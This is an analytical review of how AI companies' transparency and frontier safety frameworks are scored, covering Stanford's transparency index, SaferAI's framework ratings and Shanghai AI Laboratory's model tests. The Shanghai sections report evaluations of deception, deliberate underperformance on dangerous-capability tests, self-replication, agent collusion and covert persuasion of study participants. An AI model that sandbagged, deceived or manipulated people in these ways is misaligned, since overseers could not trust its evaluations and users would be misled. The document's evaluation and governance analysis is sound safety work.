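*Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023), a paper on detecting AI-written text, objected that the Stanford exercise's hand-assigned scores become outdated as models change. The Stanford researchers and colleagues at other universities have since repeated the scoring with their own instrument, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company discloses some fact about its resources, its model or the model's use. They published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

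| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index happen to test the peer-ceiling argument. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 at least one company satisfied each of 82 of the 100 indicators, while the highest-scoring company satisfied 54. Within seven months, by May 2024, one developer had scored 85 on the same indicators, passing the 2023 peer ceiling of 82.

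That supports the reasoning of June 2023, at least where the requirement is to publish something. But the method had changed in the companies' favor by 2024, when they could submit reports that answered each indicator directly. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators.

IBM's score of 95 in 2025 shows that one organisation can disclose nearly everything about both the resources behind a model and its distribution and use, even when anyone can download the weights. IBM earned all 34 points for resources and 33 of the 36 for distribution and use. However, disclosing information about a model's use is easier than controlling that use. Under the 2025 rules, a company that lacks a piece of information can often earn the point by saying so and naming the party that has it, so an open developer can score well on use without being able to monitor it.

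The developers of the most capable models disclose less than IBM. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI scored 14, the same as the image-generation company Midjourney. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points on resources. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies mainly to how much each one prioritizes transparency. If they are right, companies could make most of the missing disclosures but don't want to. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, so its success doesn't show how much a frontier developer would lose by publishing the same facts.

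The drop in the average from 58 to 41 may partly reflect changes to the indicators. Only nine stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

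A provider can also earn a high total while scoring poorly on risk. Fortune (2023) reports that Hugging Face came second in the 2023 edition with 53 points for BLOOMZ, a version of the model that had topped the June ranking, but scored 0% on both risks and mitigations.

The 2025 edition also partly measures how much outsiders miss when they work from public documents. Two team members scored each of 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4%, without correcting for chance. If each awarded a point about 31% of the time, roughly the average before companies responded, they would agree by chance 57% of the time and kappa would be about 0.75, almost the same as in June 2023.

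Reliable scorers can still overlook evidence. For the six companies that submitted no report, the team searched by hand and also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company but missed information the team had found on 8. When the team sent all 13 companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. In June 2023, Bommasani and colleagues invited providers to respond only after the scores were public, so some of the zeros may reflect documents the scorers never found.

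## SaferAI's scoring of twelve company frameworks

The Stanford scorers searched everything companies had published and still missed some of it. SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, searched only one document per company, its frontier AI framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Each of the 780 scores comes with reasons, any relevant quotations and advice on how the company could improve.

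SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, also counted research papers and system cards. The team dropped these because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something a company tried once, and because companies that publish a lot would have had an advantage. SaferAI released ratings on the 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and rescored companies that updated their frameworks during the study.

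### Borrowing from reactors, aircraft and banks

The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, mostly at SaferAI. The two papers share three authors. SaferAI made each of the framework's four parts a dimension worth a quarter of the total score.

In risk identification, a company works out what could go wrong. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches into what could follow, while a fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. Engineers use the two together to produce scenarios whose likelihood and severity they can estimate. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to build their risk models in the same way.

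They also want testers to look for risks that nobody has listed yet. For example, once models could take in very long documents, a model might help with a biological weapon by using papers the user supplied, even if it had learned nothing dangerous in training.

In risk analysis and evaluation, the developer starts from its risk tolerance and translates it into if-then commitments. The "if" side sets a measurable threshold for a key risk indicator, a proxy for danger such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and the "then" side sets one for a key control indicator, a proxy for the strength of the safeguards such as how often users bypass them. Campos and colleagues suggest choosing the thresholds through structured surveys of experts. The experts might estimate which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chances of planting malware in an S&P 500 company by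 10 percentage points.

Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves. Containment measures stop people from stealing the model, and deployment measures stop users from misusing it. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model able to cause harm by itself will not do so.

Risk governance concerns who makes decisions about risk. Banks and other organizations separate the executives who take risks from the risk officers who challenge them and the auditors who check both. SaferAI looks for the same roles at AI companies, along with board oversight, whistleblower protection and public reporting.

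The team scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the practice, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail. Saying the company "may" do something earns less than saying it "will". The team then averages the scores, weighting each criterion by how important the team considers it.

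### How risk tolerance became a score

Risk tolerance is an example of how a principle becomes a score. In aviation, a regulator sets the tolerance. Campos and colleagues would prefer the same for AI, but they want each developer to state its own tolerance until a regulator sets one. SaferAI turned this into three equally weighted criteria: the company should describe its tolerance for every type of risk, attach a probability to it, and express both probability and severity in numbers.

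To meet the description criterion, a framework must state clearly and explicitly the most risk the company will accept, though a scenario in words is enough. Meta scored highest, at 75%. Its framework lists catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The scorers accepted this list as an implicit statement of risk tolerance but wanted to know what counted as widespread.

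Amazon scored 25%. Its framework mentions "severe public safety risks" and sets capability thresholds, such as a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The scorers treated these thresholds as an implicit risk tolerance too. They advised Amazon to state separately how much harm it would accept and at what probability.

xAI's framework includes figures, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. It got 50% because it gives no tolerance for loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that its operators can no longer direct or stop. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

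These reasons are clear enough to dispute. The criterion calls for an explicit tolerance, and according to the scorers, neither Meta nor Amazon states one. Meta describes harm in the world, while Amazon mostly describes what a model can do. That justifies some gap in their scores, but 50 points seems like a lot.

The effect on the total is small. This criterion makes up a third of the marks for defining a tolerance, which make up 80% of the marks for setting one. Setting a tolerance is worth 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is worth 25% of the total. The criterion's overall weight is therefore 1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023, so a difference of 50 points on it changes a company's total by about 1.2 points. Even so, Meta would have dropped from just ahead of Google DeepMind to just behind if it had got 25% like Amazon, so small differences in the ranking mean very little.

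The scoring is also stricter than the framework behind it. Campos and colleagues allow companies, for now, to define their tolerance by putting a probability on a scenario described in words. A company that did this would still score 0% for a fully numerical tolerance, so it could get at most 67% for defining its tolerance. No company comes close to that. The best score for attaching a probability is 10%, and all twelve companies score 0% for a fully numerical tolerance.

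### The results

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
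| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The table covers only companies that have a framework. Six others, including Mistral, had promised one but not published it. If each of them counted as zero, the median would fall from 18% to about 14%.

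Some frameworks score low partly because they have a different purpose. METR observes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere comes last overall but has the highest score of any company, 75%, for ranking possible harms by likelihood and severity.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. A company that takes the scorers' advice will naturally include what they look for. G42 also raises the peer ceiling, because no other company did as well on a few criteria. Under the study's weights, leaving G42 out would lower the overall ceiling from 54% to about 52% and the governance ceiling from 75% to about 70%, but it would not change the main findings.

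### What companies could do now

A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score three times the median overall. The gap between that company's score and the median is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 22 points. SaferAI tentatively suggests that AI companies can copy governance practices from older industries but mostly haven't, whereas the methods for analysing frontier AI risk may not exist yet.

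The governance scores fit this explanation well. OpenAI and Naver each get 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI also gets 90% for a safety group that advises management, as do G42 for a management risk committee and Anthropic and G42 for letting staff report breaches safely. None of these measures requires new science, yet the median score is 0% both for having a risk committee and for having an executive risk officer.

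Some companies may only need to extend the role of a committee they already have. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all score 0% for board oversight, although US stock exchanges require listed companies like these to have a board audit committee. SaferAI would have accepted an audit committee if the frameworks had given it a role in AI risk.

One reason to be cautious about the governance ceiling is that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Promising to hold back a dangerous model is easier for a company that is unlikely to build one soon than for a leading developer, which could have to give up a product launch to keep the promise.

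Much of the difficulty in risk analysis is real. No company sets a numerical target for its deployment safeguards, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to bypass them. Choosing a number is easy, but to justify it a developer would need to know how many people will try to bypass the safeguards and how much harm each success could do.

But some of the requirements with low scores are not hard to meet. Only Google DeepMind gets any credit for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance, and it scores 10%, though a company could hold a public consultation without a technical breakthrough. Under risk treatment, all twelve companies score 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, though any of them could make that promise immediately.

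### Gaps that recur across companies

SaferAI gives nine companies 0% for looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three at most 10%. The peer ceiling clearly understates what is feasible here. OpenAI's first framework set up a workstream to identify new categories of risk as they emerged, but a later version left it out. SaferAI scored only the later version, so the ceiling doesn't reflect the earlier commitment.

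Within risk treatment, companies score lowest on loss of control, with a median of 6%. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%, for listing conditions that would make a misaligned model acceptable, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that it is "actively researching approaches". SaferAI accepts that this vagueness may reflect honest uncertainty about an unsolved problem, but outsiders cannot tell from it what the company would do if a dangerous model arrived before the research succeeded.

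Many companies also let themselves avoid their most important commitments. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might continue developing a model that was as dangerous as a rival's. Executives make the final decision at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's leaders can act without their safety advisory group.

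Few companies commit to having anyone check afterwards. Seven get 0% for internal audit, and Microsoft scores highest, at 50%. Outside review is somewhat more common. G42 promises an annual external audit of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic promises a review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether they reduce risk.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and SaferAI found that both weakened commitments without clear justification. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. It also removed specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

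Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version of its framework refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". SaferAI acknowledges that a company may change its wording because it has learned something, or may do so without changing its internal practice, but outsiders cannot tell unless the company explains the change.

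According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored included a promise to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. When Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published its reasons at length.

### How far to trust the scores

The SaferAI team acknowledges that a company's conduct may be better or worse than its framework. In July 2025, for instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's framework still gets 75% for public disclosure of risks, the joint highest score.

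A company may also do more than it writes down. The team replies that companies ought to publicly document the practices its criteria cover, so failing to do so is itself a shortcoming. This is a good answer for whistleblower policies but a weaker one for security, where Amazon got the top score partly by naming its encryption standards and another company might have sound reasons to publish less.

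SaferAI mostly scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A developer could score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high for a dangerous model to reach. It could also score well for promising an external audit even if the auditors it then hired lacked the necessary expertise.

Scoring also takes judgement, as the case of Meta and Amazon shows. One researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything. Nobody scored the frameworks a second time independently, so there is no agreement statistic like Stanford's kappa of 0.74. Readers can instead check the published reasons for the scores. The paper has a few slips. Meta's three scores for risk indicators average 25% under the printed weights, but the paper gives 33%, which adds less than half a point to Meta's total. An appendix also praises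 Google DeepMind for three named councils that its new framework no longer mentions, according to the main text.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) leaves much more to judgement than SaferAI's scoring does. Seven experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. Their evidence included public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five companies answered. Each expert gave one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Readers therefore cannot trace a grade to a particular sentence in a framework, which they can do with SaferAI's scores. However, the experts could consider lawsuits, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers, which SaferAI's method excludes.

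In the domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four dimensions and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel assign the grades. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. SaferAI ranked the companies in the same order, except that it put Meta one point above Google DeepMind. The match supports SaferAI's scores only modestly, because the two exercises shared evidence and several companies had updated their frameworks in between. The panel also found that more companies had backed away from their commitments, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or abandoning pledges to pause unilaterally.

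### Should early frameworks be precise?

SaferAI treats vagueness as a fault, but Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that rough, thinly justified commitments may be the fastest way to make progress. Karnofsky later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

Karnofsky doubted that AI companies could simply copy older industries. Risk assessment for nuclear plants covers a limited set of ways a reactor core could be damaged, and drug trials measure health effects that researchers choose in advance. AI could cause many kinds of harm, some of them poorly understood. When Karnofsky wrote, the models that would clearly pose the worst dangers did not yet exist, so nobody could study them or collect accident statistics. He thought that mature risk management could take decades. In the meantime, he wanted companies to treat a framework like an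 early version of a product, which they release, try out and keep improving. He thought critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

The SaferAI team concedes much of this. It calls its benchmark aspirational, says that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and concludes that current frameworks suit internal learning better than outside accountability. But legislators now rely on these frameworks for accountability. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had violated a promise to "consider" something. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

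The revisions that SaferAI tracked don't help Karnofsky's case either. If companies were learning from experience, their commitments should become more precise, or at least change for stated reasons. xAI's and Google DeepMind's commitments mostly became vaguer, and neither company clearly explained why. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that frequent revision alone does not ensure better commitments.

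Karnofsky's argument is strongest for risk analysis, where developers lack the knowledge to set well-founded numbers. It is a much weaker excuse for the gaps in governance, because a company can appoint an internal auditor without understanding how a future model might help build a weapon.

SaferAI gives almost no credit for the kind of progress Karnofsky wants to see. Continuous updating appears only as one example of a good risk culture, in a criterion worth less than 1% of the total score. If a company published a rough framework, revised it every three months and reported which open questions it had settled, its score would barely change unless the text became more detailed.

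## Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework run on actual models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which Microsoft uses in its framework, lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. SaferAI's scorers could mark a company down for such a phrase without needing to find out whether any model had reached the threshold.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a frontier AI framework written with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. The two organisations released test results alongside it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework's thresholds to 18 models, all made by other organisations. Because the models themselves were tested, a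 developer could not improve its result by writing a more detailed policy.

### Lines and zones

The framework breaks each risk into three parts. The deployment environment is the model's setting, including its users, the rules that apply and any oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to occur. In one of the cyber tests, the environment is a computer with security tools and internet access, the threat source is an attacker with some knowledge, and the enabling capabilities include reasoning, coding and using the security tools.

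A red line is an outcome that the framework treats as intolerable. A yellow line is a scenario that could lead to such an outcome, and it serves as an early warning. The two lines sort models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model routinely if they keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

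Both kinds of line describe events in the world, but a laboratory mostly measures what a model can do in a test, so someone has to decide which test result corresponds to which line.

### How a score became a zone

The 18 models came from seven developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Thirteen had downloadable weights and five were proprietary. The researchers ran some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The sample left out some of the strongest models of the time. It included Claude Sonnet 4, for example, but not Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had already adopted stricter safeguards because of its biological capabilities. The laboratory's conclusion about "all recent frontier AI models" is therefore too broad.

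For most tests, the researchers computed a safety score from 0 to 1, and the yellow line is a minimum score. In the simplest case, the safety score is one minus the model's success rate at a dangerous task. One cyber test consisted of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and had its yellow line at 0.6, so a model would cross it by solving more than 40% of them. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 25%. Llama 3.1 8B solved none, so its perfect safety score reflects only a lack of hacking skill.

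The second cyber test had 15 simulated attacks, and its line was set at 50% of the available points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, with 41.7%. Attacks on single vulnerabilities carried 30% of the points, and a chain of linked attacks across a network carried 20%. A model that succeeded at all of these attacks and no others would have scored exactly 50%, without crossing the line. No model had completed the full chain, but the first to do so should surely trigger a warning.

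For laboratory biology, the researchers set the line at human experts' average error rate on two troubleshooting tests. Experts scored 38.4% on the first, which involves finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and 79.0% on the second, so their average error rate was (61.6 + 21.0) / 2 = 41.3%. A model with a lower error rate would cross the line. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the experts on the first test with 45.1% but scored only 64.8% on the second. Its average error rate was about 45%, so it stayed just on the safe side of the line.

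| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Verdict in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and simulated attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Conversations meant to change an opinion | Most models in the yellow zone |
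| Strategic deception and scheming | Honesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Whether a model appears to follow its developers' goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
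| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud | No zone assigned |

The laboratory also concluded that no model had crossed a red line, but in at least two areas it had no adequate way to check. It considered existing cyber benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to test for the red line, and wanted security experts to make the final judgement. It also acknowledged that tests of persuasion in single conversations could not establish whether a model was capable of mass manipulation. The yellow verdicts are uncertain too. Every model passed both cyber tests, but the researchers could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the yellow line, and they recommended extra safeguards for any that came close.

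### From a written line to a verdict on persuasion

Persuasion is the easiest area to follow from start to finish, because the researchers tested it on people. The red line in this area is severe or autonomous mass manipulation. To judge a particular model against it, the researchers had to make at least five decisions that the wording of the line left open.

To test whether models could manipulate people's opinions, the researchers recruited 8,913 participants and gave each one three of nine topics, such as expanding nuclear energy or banning disposable plastics. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10, discussed the topic with one of ten models for more than five turns, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model to pose as a helpful assistant while pushing the participant towards the opposite view. The experiment was large and fairly direct, but a conversation about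 disposable plastics may be a poor guide to manipulation in an election, and the researchers did not check whether the new opinions lasted.

In the published breakdown, any movement in the intended direction counts as success. Someone who moved from 1 to 2 on nuclear energy would count as persuaded while still strongly opposing it. The researchers also describe success as a final vote on the intended side, which is a much stricter test. By the lenient definition, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 63.1% of conversations. Participants did not move in 22.3% and moved the opposite way in 14.6%.

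Third, the researchers had to decide what to compare these rates with. They describe no control group, so readers cannot tell how many people would have changed their rating after talking to a human or reading a balanced article. Some would probably have changed it because they were asked twice, especially if their first answer was extreme.

After seeing the results, the researchers proposed a safety score of 0.4 as the yellow line, which means a success rate of 60%. They did not explain why 60% would be an early sign of mass manipulation. Recounting their results at other cut-offs shows that the choice matters a great deal. In the right-hand column, the same ten models discussed the same nine topics with o4-mini as the participant.

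| Success rate that crosses the line | Models over the line with human participants | Models over the line with a simulated participant |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| More than 55% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| More than 60% (the laboratory's choice) | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| More than 65% | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Finally, the laboratory had to decide which experiment should determine the models' ratings. It put most models in the yellow zone because of their "effective influence on humans", but only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the yellow line with human participants. The other models in that zone crossed it only with simulated participants. The researchers found that AI models are easier to persuade than people and warned against using them as direct substitutes. By their own evidence, one model should have been rated yellow and the other nine green.

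A further experiment, on ballot proposals, adds another complication. The simulated voter could only support or oppose each proposal, so the researchers adjusted the safety score for a 50% baseline:

safety score = (1 − success rate) / (1 − 0.5)

On this scale, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a success rate of 80%, but the researchers stated a single line of 60% for persuasion. Of the 23 model versions in this experiment, 20 exceeded 60% and nine exceeded 80%, so 11 would change zones depending on which formula a reader took as official.

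The experiment still has value because it ranks the models on a task that matters, and the researchers published enough detail for others to repeat the calculations. But two competent teams could use the same framework and run the same conversations, and one could flag nearly every model while the other flagged none.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Several of the other results depend on proxy tasks, which stand in for dangers that researchers cannot test safely or cheaply. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, all the models beat the expert score of 60.5%, including a small one that got 73.5%. Only two experts set that score, and they worked without outside resources. Shanghai AI Laboratory also cites earlier studies in which models that answered 60–75% of such questions correctly gave people no significant advantage over using the internet alone. Beating the experts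 on this test is weak evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score on its self-replication benchmark would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself, or that it would try to do so unprompted.

The Shanghai researchers had no expert baseline for predicting whether a protein is toxic, so they provisionally set one at 80%. They also set a minimum refusal rate of 80% on two sets of harmful requests. Counting errors and refusals as safe, they averaged the results into one yellow line for biological knowledge: (39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4, or about 55%. A model that scores below that line is in the yellow zone.

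Under this formula, a high refusal rate can offset a model's dangerous knowledge. That is reasonable when the developer controls access, but users can retrain a downloadable model until it stops refusing. Llama 3.1 8B scores about 64% and so stays out of the yellow zone. If someone removed all its refusals and left its knowledge unchanged, its score would fall to about 20%. Testers have to decide whether to classify the model as released or the version an attacker would use.

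Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In the hacking puzzles, each model had one run of at most 30 messages, and many runs ended at that limit. The researchers describe their biological tests as low-effort too, and suspect that with better prompting some models might already have crossed the troubleshooting line. The results of AISI's own tests from the same period were more worrying. AISI reports that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025 and now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting.

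A model might also hold back deliberately. To study this, the Shanghai researchers told models to answer exactly 25% of a set of general questions correctly, then compared the results with the models' normal performance. This tests whether a model can underperform on request, but not whether it would do so unasked when it recognised a test of dangerous capabilities. A model that did so would get a higher safety score, because the laboratory's formula raises the score for every hacking puzzle the model fails.

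The honesty test avoids part of this problem by comparing a model with itself. The researchers first asked neutral questions to establish what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else. Claude Sonnet 4's statements matched its earlier answers in 93.5% of the clear-cut cases, and DeepSeek-V3's in only 45.2%. Most models still ended up in the green zone for deception, so a model can evidently contradict itself quite often under pressure without triggering the early warning.

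The laboratory also measured only the dangers for which benchmarks were available. It did not test whether models could carry out biological research autonomously or use specialised biological tools, because no standard tests existed, although it acknowledged that these abilities could matter a great deal. Stanford's scorers similarly dropped the EU requirements that they could not check from public documents. Developers can fill some of these gaps with internal data, as Anthropic does when it judges its own thresholds, but outside testers usually have only the model.

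### The EU AI Act as a set of benchmarks

In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI had tried something similar with the EU AI Act. Their project, COMPL-AI, translated the Act's broad principles into technical requirements for language models and matched these to existing benchmarks. They tested 12 models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. The models are long out of date, but the method is still a useful comparison because it starts from legal duties rather than catastrophic outcomes.

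Some of the Act's duties translate fairly directly into tests. The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so a tester can ask a model whether it is human. Tests cover other duties only in part. COMPL-AI tested for copyright problems by checking whether a model reproduces protected text from memory. A model could pass even if its developer had no right to train on the text, because the test detects only copying in the output.

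Many of the Act's requirements cannot be turned into model benchmarks. Human oversight of a high-risk system depends on its interface and on whether the person in charge has the training and authority to intervene. A quality management system consists of a company's procedures and records. An assessor cannot work out the energy used in training from a model's answers. Checking these requirements takes documents or access to the organisation, so a company could break the law even if its model had excellent benchmark scores.

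### Later editions

Shanghai AI Laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The laboratory revised its tests in five of the seven areas, leaving those for biological and chemical risks and for collusion unchanged. The number of simulated cyberattack scenarios rose from 15 to 32, and the persuasion tests covered ten newly released models. For AI research, the team added tests of whether agents develop unsafe habits as they accumulate memories and tools.

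Newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than the previous generation. Liu and colleagues also found that training a model on data that was only 1–5% flawed could make it dishonest across many subjects. Much of the new work concerns remedies. One training method reduced the shift in opinion that persuasive models could cause by up to 62%. Simple safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against bad habits.

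The overview of results no longer gives each test a zone, which makes the two editions hard to compare. The old yellow lines cannot be reused unchanged, because the researchers set the 0.5 line for the original 15 cyber scenarios, and a score of 0.5 on 32 harder ones would mean something different. A threshold tied to a benchmark has to be recalibrated each time the benchmark changes.

Concordia AI runs a separate monitor to track changes over time. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the monitor's first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers and risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

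The framework has reached version 2.0, with specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, persuasion and loss of control. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a companion for models with downloadable weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the red and yellow lines and adds a fourth part to the analysis, societal resilience. It argues that developers should set lower capability thresholds for action on these models, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. Two models with identical test scores could therefore belong in different zones if their developers planned to release them differently.

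## Trials in which companies try out draft rules

Policy prototyping, in which companies try out a draft rule themselves, can show whether their staff can understand the rule and how much work it gives them. Benchmarks don't measure either, although Shanghai AI Laboratory could run them on a model without its developer's help. The organisers of policy prototyping borrowed the idea from product design, where a company shows customers a rough version of a product before building the final one.

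Fifty-three companies spent three weeks in June and July 2022 working through parts of the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Open Loop, a policy programme that Meta runs and funds, organised the trial with the Estonian government and Malta's Digital Innovation Authority. Andrade and Zarra (2022) reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The trial took place on a closed online forum. The organisers showed participants excerpts from the draft and asked multiple-choice questions about whether the text was clear and whether they could comply. Participants then discussed open questions, and moderators asked them to clarify or expand on their answers. In all, 62 people wrote 2,966 posts. Five activities covered the roles of different companies (Article 3), risk management (Article 9), data quality (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), and transparency and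 human oversight (Articles 13 and 14). Most of these duties would apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that helps courts sentence people.

Most participants found most of the provisions clear and feasible. Their objections to particular phrases are more useful than this overall finding, because legislators can act on them.

### Roles, risks and paperwork

The draft placed most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system (or has one developed) and markets it under its own name. A user was an organisation that used the system in its work. Participants generally understood both definitions, but 45% of 48 respondents disagreed that the distinction is always clear. Many providers also use other companies' AI in their own products.

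In one exercise, a hospital uses a machine learning model that a company has put on the market. Most participants called the company the provider and the hospital the user. Several added that these roles could change if the hospital trained the model on new data or used it for something the company had not intended. Andrade and Zarra concluded that a two-way split borrowed from product law does not fit AI very well.

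The trial's design may have exaggerated this problem. Under Article 28 of the same draft, anyone who substantially modified a high-risk system or changed its intended purpose took on the provider's duties. The trial did not cover that article, so participants may have found a gap in the excerpt that the full draft partly filled.

A harder exercise involved a retailer that hires a consulting firm to build a recruitment model. The firm trains it on a marketing company's data, using another company's open-source software, and the model is biased against women. Participants most often held the retailer liable, but some blamed the consulting firm for not testing the model, and others blamed the data supplier. The disagreement shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. It is weaker evidence about the draft, because the organisers asked who was liable for the harm, and some participants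 doubted that the AI Act should settle that question.

Most of the 45 respondents said they understood what the draft meant by "known and foreseeable risks", and most were somewhat confident that they could assess the risks and misuse of their own systems. But most of the companies had no dedicated system for managing AI risk, or were still developing one, so they had little experience on which to base that confidence.

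The companies' examples also suggest that they may not have fully understood the requirement. They mostly named causes of harm, such as biased data or a model whose performance declines, and said less about the effects on people. A developer who writes "biased data", for example, hasn't yet considered that an employer might reject qualified women because of it. Andrade and Zarra noticed this and recommended more guidance, especially for small companies.

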